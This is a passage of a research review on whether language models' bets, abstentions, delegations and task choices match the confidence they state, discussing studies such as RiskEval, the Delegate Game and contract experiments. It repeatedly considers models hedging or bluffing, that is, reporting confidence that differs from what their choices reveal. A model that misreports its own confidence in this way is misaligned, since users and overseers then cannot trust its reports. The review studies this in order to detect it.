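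The coin control rules out some explanations, because it shows that most of the models could follow the instructions, work out the size of a bet and spot the underpriced side of a simple market. It is weak evidence of how they behave when they have to judge the probability themselves, because the answer to the coin question is common knowledge and no price should change it. The printed coin prompt also contains an arithmetical error. According to the prompt, someone who believes Yes is 15% likely when the price is 25% should bet $13.30 on No, but the Kelly formula gives $40. This would not affect the correct bet on heads. The Metaculus prompt gives an example only for Yes, which avoids the error but means the model has to work out bets on No itself.

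Even when a bet truly contradicts a forecast, the model may not be hedging. For example, it might forecast a 60% chance of an event. If it then bets on No at a price of 45.4%, its choice implies a probability below 45.4%, so it acts on less confidence in the event than it states. If it bets on Yes at a price of 80%, its choice implies a probability above 80%, which does look like a hedge. The match rate counts both bets as failures. It also counts a bet on Yes at 45.4% as a success, even if the model is acting on a probability of 95%.

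Researchers could improve the experiment by recording the probability the model forms after seeing the price and comparing the bet with that. If the two agreed, the contradiction would be between the model's earlier and later forecasts rather than between its belief and its action. Pal and colleagues suggest asking a model to state its belief before it acts, to reduce the discrepancy, and they accept that some of the inconsistencies may come from poor methods of measuring confidence.

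### Searching for an answer and standing by one

The tool-use test gave the models 400 trivia questions. For each one, they could either answer or use a search tool that the prompt described as reliably correct. The prompt told them to search only if they were unsure. Searching carried no penalty, so there was no particular confidence level at which a model should have started to search. The researchers therefore tested only whether a model searched more often when it was less confident. Low confidence did not reliably lead to a search.

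In the similar user-challenge test, the user told the model that its answer was wrong, and the researchers recorded whether the model changed it. A consistent model should change its answer more often when it is less confident. Pal and colleagues divided the answers into ten bands by confidence and calculated the rank correlation between confidence and how often the model kept its answer. The correlation is 1 if that rate rises with each higher band and −1 if it falls with each higher band.

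The GPT models often bet against their forecasts, but they were the most consistent when a user challenged them. Averaged over four tests of coding, factual knowledge, science and mathematics, GPT-4o scored 0.84 for this consistency and GPT-4o mini 0.88, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.56. A model's coherence in one kind of decision is evidently a poor guide to its coherence in another.

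The scores also depend heavily on how the researchers measure confidence. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, Llama scored −0.89 when they used token probabilities, which makes it look almost perfectly irrational, as if it gives up the answers it is surest of. It scored 0.64 when they used agreement among 100 repeated samples, which suggests that it mostly behaves sensibly. Any claim that a model acts against its beliefs therefore assumes that the chosen measure captures those beliefs.

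Across the three experiments, the average correlation between a model's calibration and its consistency, meaning how well its actions matched its confidence, was only 0.17. For betting, the correlations in the first version of the paper ranged from −0.46 to 0.25, depending on the utility function and the measure of confidence. These figures come from seven models, and with so few, a single rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically distinguishable from zero. The results don't support using calibration, which is easier to test, to predict consistency, but they can't rule out a moderate link.

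### Wagers of different sizes

In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) let models choose how much to stake and found that larger bets were much more likely to be right.

In a small pilot study, some models bet on the performance of others. Six models answered 100 questions in mathematics and logic, such as whether a large number is prime. Three other models (Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking) read the questions and short descriptions of the six, and predicted which of the six would answer each question correctly. They made their predictions in four rounds of 25 questions and saw the results after each round.

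In the control condition, the predictors answered only yes or no. In the incentive condition, they also staked between 1 and 100,000 units of an imaginary currency, LLMCoin, at even odds. They started with a million coins, could not stake more in a round than they had, and were told to finish with as many as possible. Each predictor went through each condition three times, for a total of 5,400 predictions per condition.

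The predictors were right 81.5% of the time with wagers and 79.1% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.089). Their accuracy rose by 12.0 percentage points between the first and last rounds when they bet and by 2.9 points when they didn't, although it started lower when they bet. Accuracy was much more clearly related to the size of the stake than to whether the predictors bet.

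| Stake in LLMCoin | Number of bets | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

Todasco concludes that betting gives a useful signal of confidence that a yes-or-no answer lacks. The figures support using stakes to rank predictions by confidence, but a stake of 20,000 coins does not correspond to any particular probability. A predictor that cared only about its expected balance would have put almost all of its first million coins on its ten surest predictions, at 100,000 each, and a single coin on each of the other 140. None of the predictors bet like this. In one run, Qwen staked one coin on every prediction in the first round and bet more only later. Those 150 bets make up about a sixth of all bets in the lowest band, and they reflect a cautious opening rather than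 doubt about each prediction.

Part of the pattern may come from the order of the rounds. Each predictor had a million coins for the 150 predictions in the first round, or about 6,700 per prediction. By the start of the fourth round, the average predictor had 4.3 million, or about 29,000 per prediction. Accuracy rose from 75% to 87% over the same period. Larger bets would therefore tend to be more accurate even if predictors staked the same amount on every prediction within a round. Comparing large and small bets within each round would show how much of the relationship remains.

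The predictors may also have needed to know little about the individual questions. Four of the six models answered at least 90% of the questions correctly, and the other two got 22% and 38%. Someone who always predicted success for the strong four and failure for the weak two would have been right 86% of the time, more often than the predictors were overall. Much of what the predictors learned from round to round may have been which models were weak. But only two of the 170 largest bets were wrong, which suggests that they could also pick out some especially safe predictions.

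The study gives little evidence of how confident a model is in its own answers. The stakes show how sure a predictor was of its forecast about another system, which it could base on that system's description and past results. Recognising that a two-billion-parameter model will probably fail at modular arithmetic is different from recognising a mistake in its own work. Todasco also did not ask the predictors to state probabilities, so there is nothing to compare the stakes with, and the study can't show whether any of the predictors hedged.

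### Bets without stakes

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) reports on 60 debates between language models on policy questions. Ten models took part, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each debate had three rounds, and after every speech, each side privately gave what the researchers called a "confidence bet", a number from 0 to 100 for how confident it was of winning.

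The average bet was 72.9 after the opening speeches and 83.3 after the closing ones. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides' final bets were above 75. Exactly one side wins each debate, so the average chance of winning is 50%. The researchers could therefore show that the models were overconfident without deciding who had won. This was useful because their panel of AI judges was unanimous in only 38.3% of the debates.

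The models were less confident when told they were debating a copy of themselves, but their average bet still rose from 64.1 to 75.2. When the prompt added that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, the average bet started at 50.0 and rose to 57.1.

These numbers are stated confidence, although they are called bets. Prasad and Nguyen asked the models to think of the bets as dollar amounts, but treated each one as the model's estimated probability of winning. The debate prompts they print attach no gain or loss to the number. In the version with public bets, they asked each model only for a number indicating how likely it thought it was to win.

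An appendix does give rules for the bets, in the instructions to a separate model that compared the bets with the debaters' private reasoning. Each debater starts with 100 tokens, the winner receives both bets and the loser forfeits its own. These rules can be read in two ways, and under either reading the bets would not have revealed the debaters' probabilities, even if the debaters had known the rules. If the winner gets back its own bet and takes the opponent's, a larger bet increases the possible loss but not the possible gain, so the best bet is zero however confident the debater is. If the winner instead receives an extra payment equal to its own bet, a debater that wants as many tokens as possible should bet all 100 when its chance of winning is above 50% and nothing when it is below.

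When a model's private reasoning contained a numerical estimate, the checking model classified the bet as departing from it in 9.4% of cases in the debates between different models, and in 20.4% when a model debated a copy of itself and both sides could see the bets. Prasad and Nguyen suggest that models adjusted their bets strategically when an opponent could see them. If so, the public bets would be bluffs rather than hedges, since most of these discrepancies were overstatements. The evidence is weak, however, because it depends on one model's classification of another's reasoning and because the setup of the public debates is unclear. The printed prompt for those debates includes the statement that the chance of winning is exactly 50%, but the results section describes them as lacking it.

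### Post-decision wagering in people

Psychologists have asked participants to answer a question and then bet money on being right, an experiment that these studies only approximate. In *Post-decision wagering objectively measures awareness* (2007), Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey proposed this kind of bet as a way to find out whether people are aware of what they know. They wanted an alternative to asking, because people differ in how they describe their experiences and may be reluctant to claim knowledge they are unsure of.

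One of their participants was a man known as GY, who had damage to his visual cortex and reported seeing nothing in part of his visual field, but could say whether a stimulus had appeared there much more accurately than chance. After each answer, he bet a small or a large amount on it at even odds. Since he was usually right, he would have made the most money by always betting large, but he often bet small. The researchers found a similar failure in people who had learned to recognise letter strings that followed hidden rules but could not explain how they did it. They concluded that these participants answered using information they were not aware of having.

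Aaron Schurger and Shlomi Sher replied in 2008 that loss aversion could produce the same bets. At even odds, a person who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains will make the larger bet only when more than two thirds confident, rather than more than half. If that person is 60% confident, and fully aware of it, they will make the smaller bet every time.

In 2010, Stephen Fleming and Raymond Dolan varied how visible a stimulus was and, separately, how much people could win or lose by betting on their answers. Changing the payoffs changed people's wagers even when the stimulus was equally visible, mostly by raising or lowering their overall willingness to bet large amounts. But when the stimulus was barely visible, their bets also became worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, so the payoffs alone could make people look less aware of what they had seen. Fleming and Dolan concluded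 that wagers are not a direct measure of confidence.

Their objection also applies to language models, but with an important difference. Persaud and colleagues drew their conclusion from small bets, where loss aversion distorts the evidence most. A researcher looking for hedges looks for large bets by a model that claims to be unsure. Loss aversion makes a model less willing to place such bets, so it can cause the researcher to miss a hedge but not to find one where there is none.

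## Answering, abstaining, delegating and taking on tasks

Answering a question is a bet if a wrong answer loses points and saying "I don't know" loses nothing. This bet needs no imaginary currency or market price. It also resembles deployment, where people want a model to answer when it can do so correctly and abstain otherwise. Models often answer when they should abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes asking an open-source model for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, but only if it knew. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

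### Penalties from 0 to 100

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* tested whether models decline to answer more often when mistakes are penalized more heavily. The experiment, called RiskEval, covered ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, and three sets of questions: GSM8K (school mathematics problems that most of these models almost always solve), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions that most of the models usually get wrong).

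In the prompt, the researchers told the model it was a careful test-taker, explained the penalty scheme described earlier and let it reply "ABSTAIN" to avoid the risk of losing λ points. They varied λ from 0 to 100 and kept the rest of the prompt the same. They asked for a numerical confidence with each answer, but never told the model the decision threshold or whether its answers were correct.

They then compared each decision with the best decision given the model's stated confidence. Policy consistency is the share of decisions that match. Normalized regret is the distance between the stated confidence and the threshold when the decision doesn't match, and zero when it does. For example, if a model states 67% confidence and answers at λ = 10, its confidence is 24 percentage points below the threshold of 91%, and its expected loss at that confidence is 2.6 points. At λ = 100, its confidence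 is 32 percentage points below the threshold, and its expected loss is 32 points.

As the penalty rose, the models kept answering most questions and stated about the same confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence was 69% across all penalties and 67% when λ was 10 or more. Policy consistency was high at low penalties, where answering is usually the right decision, but fell sharply on the two harder tests once λ reached 10. In a second version of the prompt, the researchers told the models to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain, but this made almost no difference.

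The researchers also calculated the score each model would have earned if somebody else had applied the threshold to its stated confidence. The table gives results for five of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Policy consistency | Score from its own decisions | Score with the rule imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 0.256 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
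| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 0.192 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 0.403 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking mode | 76% | 0.119 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next, thinking mode | 94% | 0.492 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The scores are average points per question divided by 1 + λ. A model that answered every question at λ = 100 and was right 20% of the time would lose about 80 points per question, which gives a score of −0.79.

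Imposing the rule improved all ten models' scores, but every score stayed below zero, the score for abstaining on every question. The answers that the rule allowed therefore still lost more points than they gained. The stated confidence was useful mainly because it was low enough to stop the models from answering. It did not identify a set of questions that they could answer for a net gain in points.

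The table also shows that policy consistency is a poor measure of good decisions. Qwen3-Next had the highest consistency of the five models and the worst score. It stated such high confidence that the rule often called for an answer, and it was often wrong. Regret has the same limitation because the researchers calculate it from the model's stated confidence, not its accuracy.

### A habit of answering

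If these decisions revealed confidence, RiskEval would have found hedging on a large scale. Answering at λ = 100 is worthwhile only for a model that is more than 99% confident, so a model that states 67% and answers anyway would be understating its confidence by more than 32 percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that a model's "true" internal probability might fit its decisions better than the figure it states.

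GPT-4.1-mini's low accuracy makes it hard to believe that hidden confidence explains its answers at λ = 100. It stated an average confidence of 91% on Humanity's Last Exam with a calibration error of 0.841, which puts its accuracy at about 7%, so it would have to have been almost certain of answers that were nearly all wrong. Low accuracy can't rule this out, since a model can be both certain and wrong. But a choice is evidence of high confidence only if the model would have chosen differently with less confidence. In a ladder of bets, the switch from accepting to refusing provides this evidence. A model that answers at every penalty from 0 to 100 never switches, so its answers fit extreme confidence and complete indifference to the penalty equally well.

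An experimenter can separate these explanations by using a scoring rule that gives a model no reason to answer, however confident it is. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) included such a rule in its tests of six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Correct answers and refusals scored zero, and wrong answers lost a point. A completely certain model would gain nothing by answering, and a model with any doubt would do better to refuse. The models refused only 6% to 42% of the GPQA questions.

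When Wu, Tam and colleagues offered the models the same payoffs in a plain gamble, with four options but no question to answer, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time. They could therefore handle these payoffs, and failed only when they had to answer a question and weigh the payoffs together. Their answers are better described as a habit than as a sign of confidence, at least in these models, which date from 2024. The habit is not completely uniform, because the models also refused some questions when wrong answers carried no penalty.

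On GSM8K in RiskEval, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 81% at penalties of 10 or more, answered nearly everything and was right about 97% of the time. Making it abstain whenever its stated confidence was too low for the penalty reduced its score slightly, from 0.005 to 0.002, because it then abstained on questions that it would have got right. Its stated confidence did understate its accuracy, but its willingness to answer adds no evidence that it privately held a higher figure. A researcher who saw only the GSM8K result could easily miss this. On Humanity's Last Exam, under the same penalties, the model also answered most of the questions that it should have declined given its stated confidence, and lost heavily. It would probably have answered the GSM8K questions whether or not it knew that it could solve them.

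A small change to the prompt can make models that usually answer abstain on most questions. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four openly published models with three to eight billion parameters, taken from different stages of their training. Most of the prompts stated a threshold t and awarded one point for a correct answer, t for abstaining and nothing for a mistake, so answering was worthwhile only if the model was more than t confident. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with the answer or with "I abstain", the average rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made the models abstain more often, but it lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point.

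Taken at face value, these decisions imply contradictory beliefs. Without the extra line, the final version of Tulu 3 abstained on only 3% of 500 questions at a threshold of 90%, so its revealed confidence would be above 90% on almost all of them. With the line, it abstained on 82% of the same questions at a threshold of 50%, so its revealed confidence would be below 50% on most of them. On at least 79% of the questions, its revealed confidence would therefore be both above 90% and below 50%.

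Moon also looked for individual decisions that no fixed belief could explain. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 50% should not answer it at 75%, because the higher threshold requires more confidence. Without the extra line, the models made at least one such reversal on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one version did so on 40%. Moon notes that random variation could contribute to this, and that reading a different threshold might change a model's belief. With the line, reversals were rare, but consistent abstention is not necessarily sensible. The final version of OLMo 3 abstained on 483 of the 500 questions at a threshold of 50%, although it was right on 32% of them when it had to answer.

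Even telling the models the probability did not help much. In another test, Moon showed them one of their own answers, told them how likely it was to be correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly), they averaged 0.037. The average rose to 0.182 when the prompt contained only the numbers and no question, which resembles the difference between the quiz and the plain gamble in the study by Wu, Tam and colleagues. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better with a supplied probability, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers and the prompt offered "I abstain", raising the threshold from 50% to 90% raised their abstention rate by only about three percentage points.

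Some models' choices do change with the stakes. According to Moon, Kalai and colleagues found that four frontier models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, although at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four scored worse than a model that always abstained. Abstention also rose with the threshold in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). Insensitivity to payoffs may therefore be a failure of particular models with particular prompts, and researchers have to check for it each time. If a model's choices don't change with the payoffs, there is no switching point from which to calculate a probability. A model that passes the check may still be using the wrong threshold.

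### Separating the answer from the decision

Wu, Tam and colleagues thought that the models had the necessary skills but failed to combine them. They tested this by splitting the task into three separate requests, a method called prompt chaining. In the first, the model answered the question. In the second, it estimated the probability that the answer was correct. In the third, it received that estimate and the payoffs, and decided whether to answer or refuse.

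Chaining helped most when wrong answers were heavily penalized. With one point for a correct answer and a loss of eight for a wrong one, the threshold for answering is 89%. The researchers scaled the scores so that a perfect performance earned 1 and refusing every question earned 0. On GPQA, the average score of the six models rose from −3.47 with a single prompt to −1.31 with chaining, and GPT-4o's rose from −3.21 to −0.05. Chaining also helped the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Listing the same three steps in one prompt had little effect. With chaining, the models explicitly calculated expected value much more often in their written reasoning. In one response without such a calculation, a model with 95% confidence refused to answer because the possible loss was larger than the possible gain, even though answering would have earned it 0.55 points on average.

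Chaining did not help when the penalty for a mistake was small. When a correct answer earns eight points and a mistake loses one, answering is worthwhile if the chance of being right is above 11%, so even a random guess among four options, with a 25% chance, is worth making. The models still refused some questions, and their average score on GPQA fell from 0.40 to 0.36. Wu, Tam and colleagues recommend removing the option to refuse in such cases.

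Chaining is a reasonable way to get better decisions from a model, but a poor way to find out whether its stated confidence is sincere. The third request contains the confidence the model has just stated, so the model can base its decision on that number instead of whatever guided its earlier choices. If the number is a hedge, the decision will probably be too cautious as well and match the stated confidence.

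The same applies when a program or a person makes the decision instead of the model, by comparing the model's stated confidence with a threshold. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Behavioral Alignment Score, which measures how well stated confidence supports such decisions. The score is based on hypothetical users with every possible threshold t between 0 and 1. Each user accepts the model's answer if its stated confidence, s, is at least t, and then gains one point if the answer is right or loses t/(1 − t) points if it is wrong. This loss is the penalty λ from RiskEval, written in terms of the threshold.

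The score for an answer is the average result over all these users. Only users with thresholds up to s accept the answer, so a correct answer scores s. For a wrong answer, adding up the losses over thresholds from 0 to s gives s + ln(1 − s), where ln is the natural logarithm. A wrong answer stated with 50% confidence scores −0.19, one stated with 90% scores −1.40, and one stated with 99% scores −3.62. The loss grows without bound as s approaches 1.

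A model does best on this score by stating its confidence truthfully. If the probability of being right is p, the expected score is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s), which is highest when s equals p. Understating confidence lowers the expected score less than overstating it by the same amount. A model that is 90% likely to be right and states 60% lowers its expected score by 0.16, while one that is 60% likely to be right and states 90% lowers it by 0.25. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues intended this asymmetry because they consider excessive caution safer than confident errors.

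They tested twelve models, including GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-R1. All twelve scored above zero on medical exam questions and below zero on the factual test SimpleQA, where scores ranged from −0.48 for DeepSeek-R1 to −3.86 for GPT-4o mini. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had almost the same calibration error on SimpleQA, at 68.1% and 68.8%, but scored −2.97 and −1.26. Llama 3.3 stated near-certainty in more of its wrong answers, which greatly increases a logarithmic penalty but hardly affects calibration error. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (October 2026) reported the same problem in agents, which are models that carry out a series of actions. The standard methods it used for comparison gave near-maximal confidence to failed attempts and scored far below zero.

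Researchers can reduce much of this overconfidence by changing how they ask. When Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues asked for three candidate answers with a probability for each, and kept the most probable one, Llama 3.3's score on SimpleQA rose from −2.97 to −0.25. In a separate test, they fitted a curve to questions with known answers and used it to convert the model's stated confidence into a more realistic figure. This raised the score to 0.02, barely above the zero a model would get if nobody ever accepted its answers.

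Such corrections may not carry over to other questions. Moon asked models whether their answers were correct, took the token probability of "correct", and adjusted it using questions with known answers. When the rule used this adjusted probability with a threshold of 50%, the models answered 46% of the questions with 71% accuracy, a better result than with the "I abstain" line. But when Moon fitted the adjustment on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, which includes questions about little-known subjects, the rule with a threshold of 75% did worse than abstaining on every question.

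Despite its name, the Behavioral Alignment Score is calculated from a model's answer and the confidence it states, not from how it behaves. A model that is unsure gets the same score as one that deliberately understates its confidence, if both give the same answer and state the same number. Researchers still have to let a model make choices to find out whether it acts on more than it says.

### The Delegate Game

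*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) gave models a choice that did not require them to state their confidence. The idea comes from research on animals, which can't report how sure they feel but can skip a trial when they are uncertain.

In the Delegate Game, the model sees a difficult question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate. The goal is for the team to get as many questions right as possible. Before the game starts, the prompt shows the model a set of earlier questions and whether the teammate answered them correctly, so it can estimate how good the teammate is.

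The payoffs resemble those used to find a matching probability, with the teammate in place of the lottery. The team earns the same point whoever gets the question right, so a model should answer when its own chance of success is higher than the teammate's. If the teammate is right 70% of the time, the model should answer when its own chance is above 70%. Unlike with the lottery, though, the model has to estimate the chance of winning from the teammate's record, and its estimate may be higher for some questions than for others.

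Ackerman used the game to see whether the models kept the questions they could answer and delegated the others, not to calculate a probability. He first had each model answer all the questions outside the game to record which ones it got right. For some models he also had the token probabilities of the multiple-choice options. He tested 17 models or modes of models, including GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on scientific and factual questions in multiple-choice and short-answer form.

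A model could do well at this by recognising which questions look hard, without consulting its own confidence. Ackerman therefore controlled for the subject, the type of answer, the length of the question and its proportion of non-alphabetic characters, along with human ratings of difficulty for the science questions. For models with token probabilities, he also controlled for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. He then calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely two things are related after accounting for the control variables.

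Many models were more likely to choose to answer a question in the game if they answered it correctly outside the game. This relationship was statistically significant but small. The largest partial correlation was 0.3, and few models showed the effect on all four sets of questions. More recent models tended to do better.

Correctness is a crude measure of a model's confidence, because a model can be confident and wrong. Ackerman therefore also measured entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one option and high when it spreads it among several. Most of the models for which he had this data were more likely to delegate questions on which their entropy had been high, with a partial correlation of nearly 0.5 in the best model. He suggests that models have access to an internal signal of confidence related to their token probabilities. Some models did just as well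 when they only stated whether they would answer or delegate, so competition between possible answers and the word for delegating can't fully explain the result.

This is better evidence that models act on confidence than anything in RiskEval, partly because it depends less on how often they answer. A model that answers too often can still delegate the questions it is least sure of. An extreme bias towards answering does weaken the test, since there is nothing to correlate if a model never delegates. Some models rarely delegated even to a teammate that had been right every time. Ackerman tested four OpenAI models on two sets of questions in two formats, and found a significant bias towards answering in fifteen of the sixteen comparisons. He thinks this bias may explain GPT-5's unimpressive results.

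The signal had little practical value for most models. A team can beat its better member only if the model keeps the right questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team was the only one to beat its better member, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. In most other cases, the team did substantially worse than its better member would have done alone. The models often relied on misleading clues. For example, several delegated factual questions with numerical answers more often than other questions, although they were better than average at them. On the questions they kept, the models changed their earlier answers nearly 30% of the time, so their confidence during the game may have differed from the confidence Ackerman measured outside it.

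Delegation therefore shows, at best, that a model is more confident about some questions than others. Ackerman did not ask the models to state their confidence on each question, so his results can't show whether they hedge. Researchers could ask for this and vary the teammate's accuracy in small steps. Almost all the models delegated more to a better teammate, which meets the basic requirement that most of the models in RiskEval failed. If a model stated 60% confidence on a group of questions but kept them even when the teammate was right 80% of the time, that would suggest it was hedging, provided it also gave up questions on which it was truly unsure. Otherwise, a bias towards answering would explain the result just as well.

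### The Second Chance Game

Ackerman's other experiment tests whether a model can predict which answer it would give. In the Second Chance Game, the model receives a question it has answered before, without its earlier answer. The prompt states, truthfully or not, that the earlier answer was wrong and instructs the model to choose a different one. To succeed, the model has to predict its usual answer and avoid giving it.

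Models often change their answers for no good reason, so Ackerman compared the game with a neutral version, in which he told the model that its response was lost in transmission and that it should choose again. He subtracted the rate of changed answers in the neutral version from the rate in the game and divided by the largest increase possible. If a model changed 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 50% in the game, its score would be 30/80, or 0.375. Many models scored above zero, but even the best changed their answers only about half as much as they should have.

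Ackerman also checked whether models changed more answers by picking at random, choosing options they considered implausible or becoming more erratic. Nearly all the models did better than chance on the questions they had originally got wrong, which they would not have done by picking at random. Most favoured the answer that had been their second choice, which they would not have done if they were choosing implausible options. Some models gave more scattered answers in the game than before, which could mean that they were adding noise. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed all the checks on both sets of multiple-choice questions.

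These models were not the best at delegating, so predicting an answer and judging how likely it is to be right may be separate abilities. The distinction matters for experiments in which a user challenges the model's answer, because a model that keeps its answer may be confident in it or may have failed to find another. In the Second Chance Game, models were more likely to change answers they had initially been uncertain about. Ackerman considers this odd, because the instruction to choose a different answer applied equally to every answer, and a person who could predict their own answers would have no reason to change only the ones they doubted.

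### Accepting work that might fail

In all these experiments, the model decides whether to give an answer it has already worked out or could produce immediately. But an agent often has to decide whether to start a task that may take a long time, and it needs to predict whether it will succeed before doing the work. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Casey Barkan, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut studied this with programming tasks.

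They first asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chances of solving each of 1,140 Python problems, and separately had them attempt the problems. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most gave higher probabilities to the problems they could solve than to those they couldn't, but more capable models made better predictions only within the Claude family.

In the second experiment, the researchers offered each model a series of nine contracts to solve programming problems. For each contract, the model stated its probability of success and decided whether to accept. If it accepted, it attempted the problem and gained $1 for success or lost $1 for failure. The prompt included all its earlier contracts, decisions and results, so it could learn from them. The researchers ran 512 of these series for each model and selected the problems so that the model could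 solve about half of them. Accepting every contract or declining every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only those it would complete successfully would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as at the start and made almost no profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half of its contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. It had mainly become more reluctant to accept, not better at telling which problems it could solve. Its stated probability of success fell much less than its acceptance rate. All the models remained overconfident, even after failing about half of the problems they attempted.

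The researchers conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given the probabilities they stated, and that the losses came from overconfidence. This seems to conflict with RiskEval because the two experiments test different things. In the contract experiment, the gain and the loss were always $1, so accepting maximised expected profit whenever the chance of success was above 50%. The models accepted more contracts when they stated higher confidence, but the experiment didn't test whether they would have required more confidence if failure had cost $10. A model that always accepted above a stated 70%, whatever the payoffs, would look sensible in this experiment but fail in RiskEval. It may also matter that the contract prompt presents accepting and declining as equal options and reports the result of each attempt, whereas a test-taker normally expects to answer.

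The finding that the models decide rationally also depends on an assumption about risk. The researchers used each model's stated probabilities and decisions to estimate how it valued gains and losses, then checked whether its decisions fitted that estimate. If a model states a probability of 60% but declines an even bet, its real confidence may be below 50%, or it may count losses more heavily than gains. The researchers adopt the second explanation and call the models risk-averse, but because the payoffs were fixed, their experiment can't easily distinguish between the two.

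The researchers had to switch off hidden reasoning in the models that had it, so that the models could not solve a problem before deciding whether to accept it. They could leave it on in a third experiment, which used 499 software repair tasks that were too long to solve in advance. Each model could use its tools up to 70 times, and after every use it stated the probability that it would eventually succeed. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on the others. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, although it was the weakest model at the tasks. The researchers did not let the models abandon a task for a smaller loss. That option would have shown whether an agent that reports growing confidence in a failing attempt would also risk the larger loss to continue it.

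## Testing whether a stated probability can explain the choices

More choices don't always show whether a model refused a bet because it had low confidence or because it strongly disliked losing. Suppose a model bets on its own answers as if it were 80% confident and valued every point equally. A model that was only 50% confident, but valued a point four times as much when its answer was right as when it was wrong, would make the same choices. If a bet wins W points or loses L, the first model values it at 0.8W − 0.2L. The second values it at 0.5 × 4W − 0.5L, which is always two and a half times as much, so both models accept the same bets. Lotteries don't distinguish the two models either, because both would have a matching probability of 80%.

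Economists call this the identification problem. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) shows that if an agent may value the same prize differently depending on whether the event happens, any belief strictly between 0 and 1 can account for its preferences once its utilities are rescaled to fit. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) points out that even a complete record of the agent's preferences would not reveal its actual belief. The early solution was to assume that a prize is worth the same to the agent whether or not the event happens. Choices can show that such utilities would fit the agent's preferences, but not that the agent has them.

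A stated probability could supply the missing information if it is the belief behind the model's choices. Researchers can't observe whether it is, but they can check whether an agent with that belief, pursuing some goal in a roughly sensible way, could have made the same choices.

### Two tests that assume no particular utility

Yamin and colleagues derive two tests of this kind in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They assume that an action's value to the agent depends on what turns out to be true, but they don't need to know those values. To allow for mistakes, they assume that the agent sets its probability q_a of taking each action a so as to maximise Σ q_a v_a − C(q), where v_a is the expected utility of the action and C is a strictly convex function. Without C, the agent would always take the best action. Depending on its form, C can make the agent err more often when two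 options are close in expected utility, or it can penalise departures from a default policy, as many methods of training language models do.

The only restriction is that the utility can't depend on any other details of the case. Otherwise, a researcher could explain any behaviour by assigning treatment a high utility for one patient and a low utility for another.

The first test checks whether the model's actions help predict the truth among cases with the same stated probability. The details of a case affect the choice of an agent of the kind described only through its belief, so the agent is equally likely to act in any two cases where its belief is the same. If it acts in one and not the other, the difference is due to chance and unrelated to the truth. Therefore, if the model's actions do predict the truth among cases with the same stated probability, that probability can't be the belief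 of any such agent, whatever its utility. The same holds for an agent that weighs losses more heavily than gains or distorts probabilities in the ways psychologists have described in people, so risk aversion can't explain a failure.

Suppose a model states 60% in each of 100 cases. It acts on 50 of them, of which 40 prove true, and doesn't act on the other 50, of which 20 prove true. Its reports are perfectly calibrated, because 60 of the 100 cases are true. Yet its actions separate cases with an 80% chance of being true from cases with a 40% chance. An agent that really gave every case a 60% chance might also act on half of them, perhaps because it was indifferent between acting and not acting, but each half would then contain about 30 true cases. A split this favourable would occur by luck only about once in 24,000 attempts.

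The model in the example uses information that it doesn't report, and a calibration score would not reveal this. Recalibrating its reports would not help, since any correction would change all 100 of them in the same way. But the mismatch between its reports and its choices doesn't show why the reports are incomplete. The model may say 60% to avoid committing itself. It may also round its probabilities, or give a slightly different number every time, so that its choices reflect differences that its reports obscure. Some reports are too low, but 60% was too high in the cases where the model held back, because the event happened in only 40% of them.

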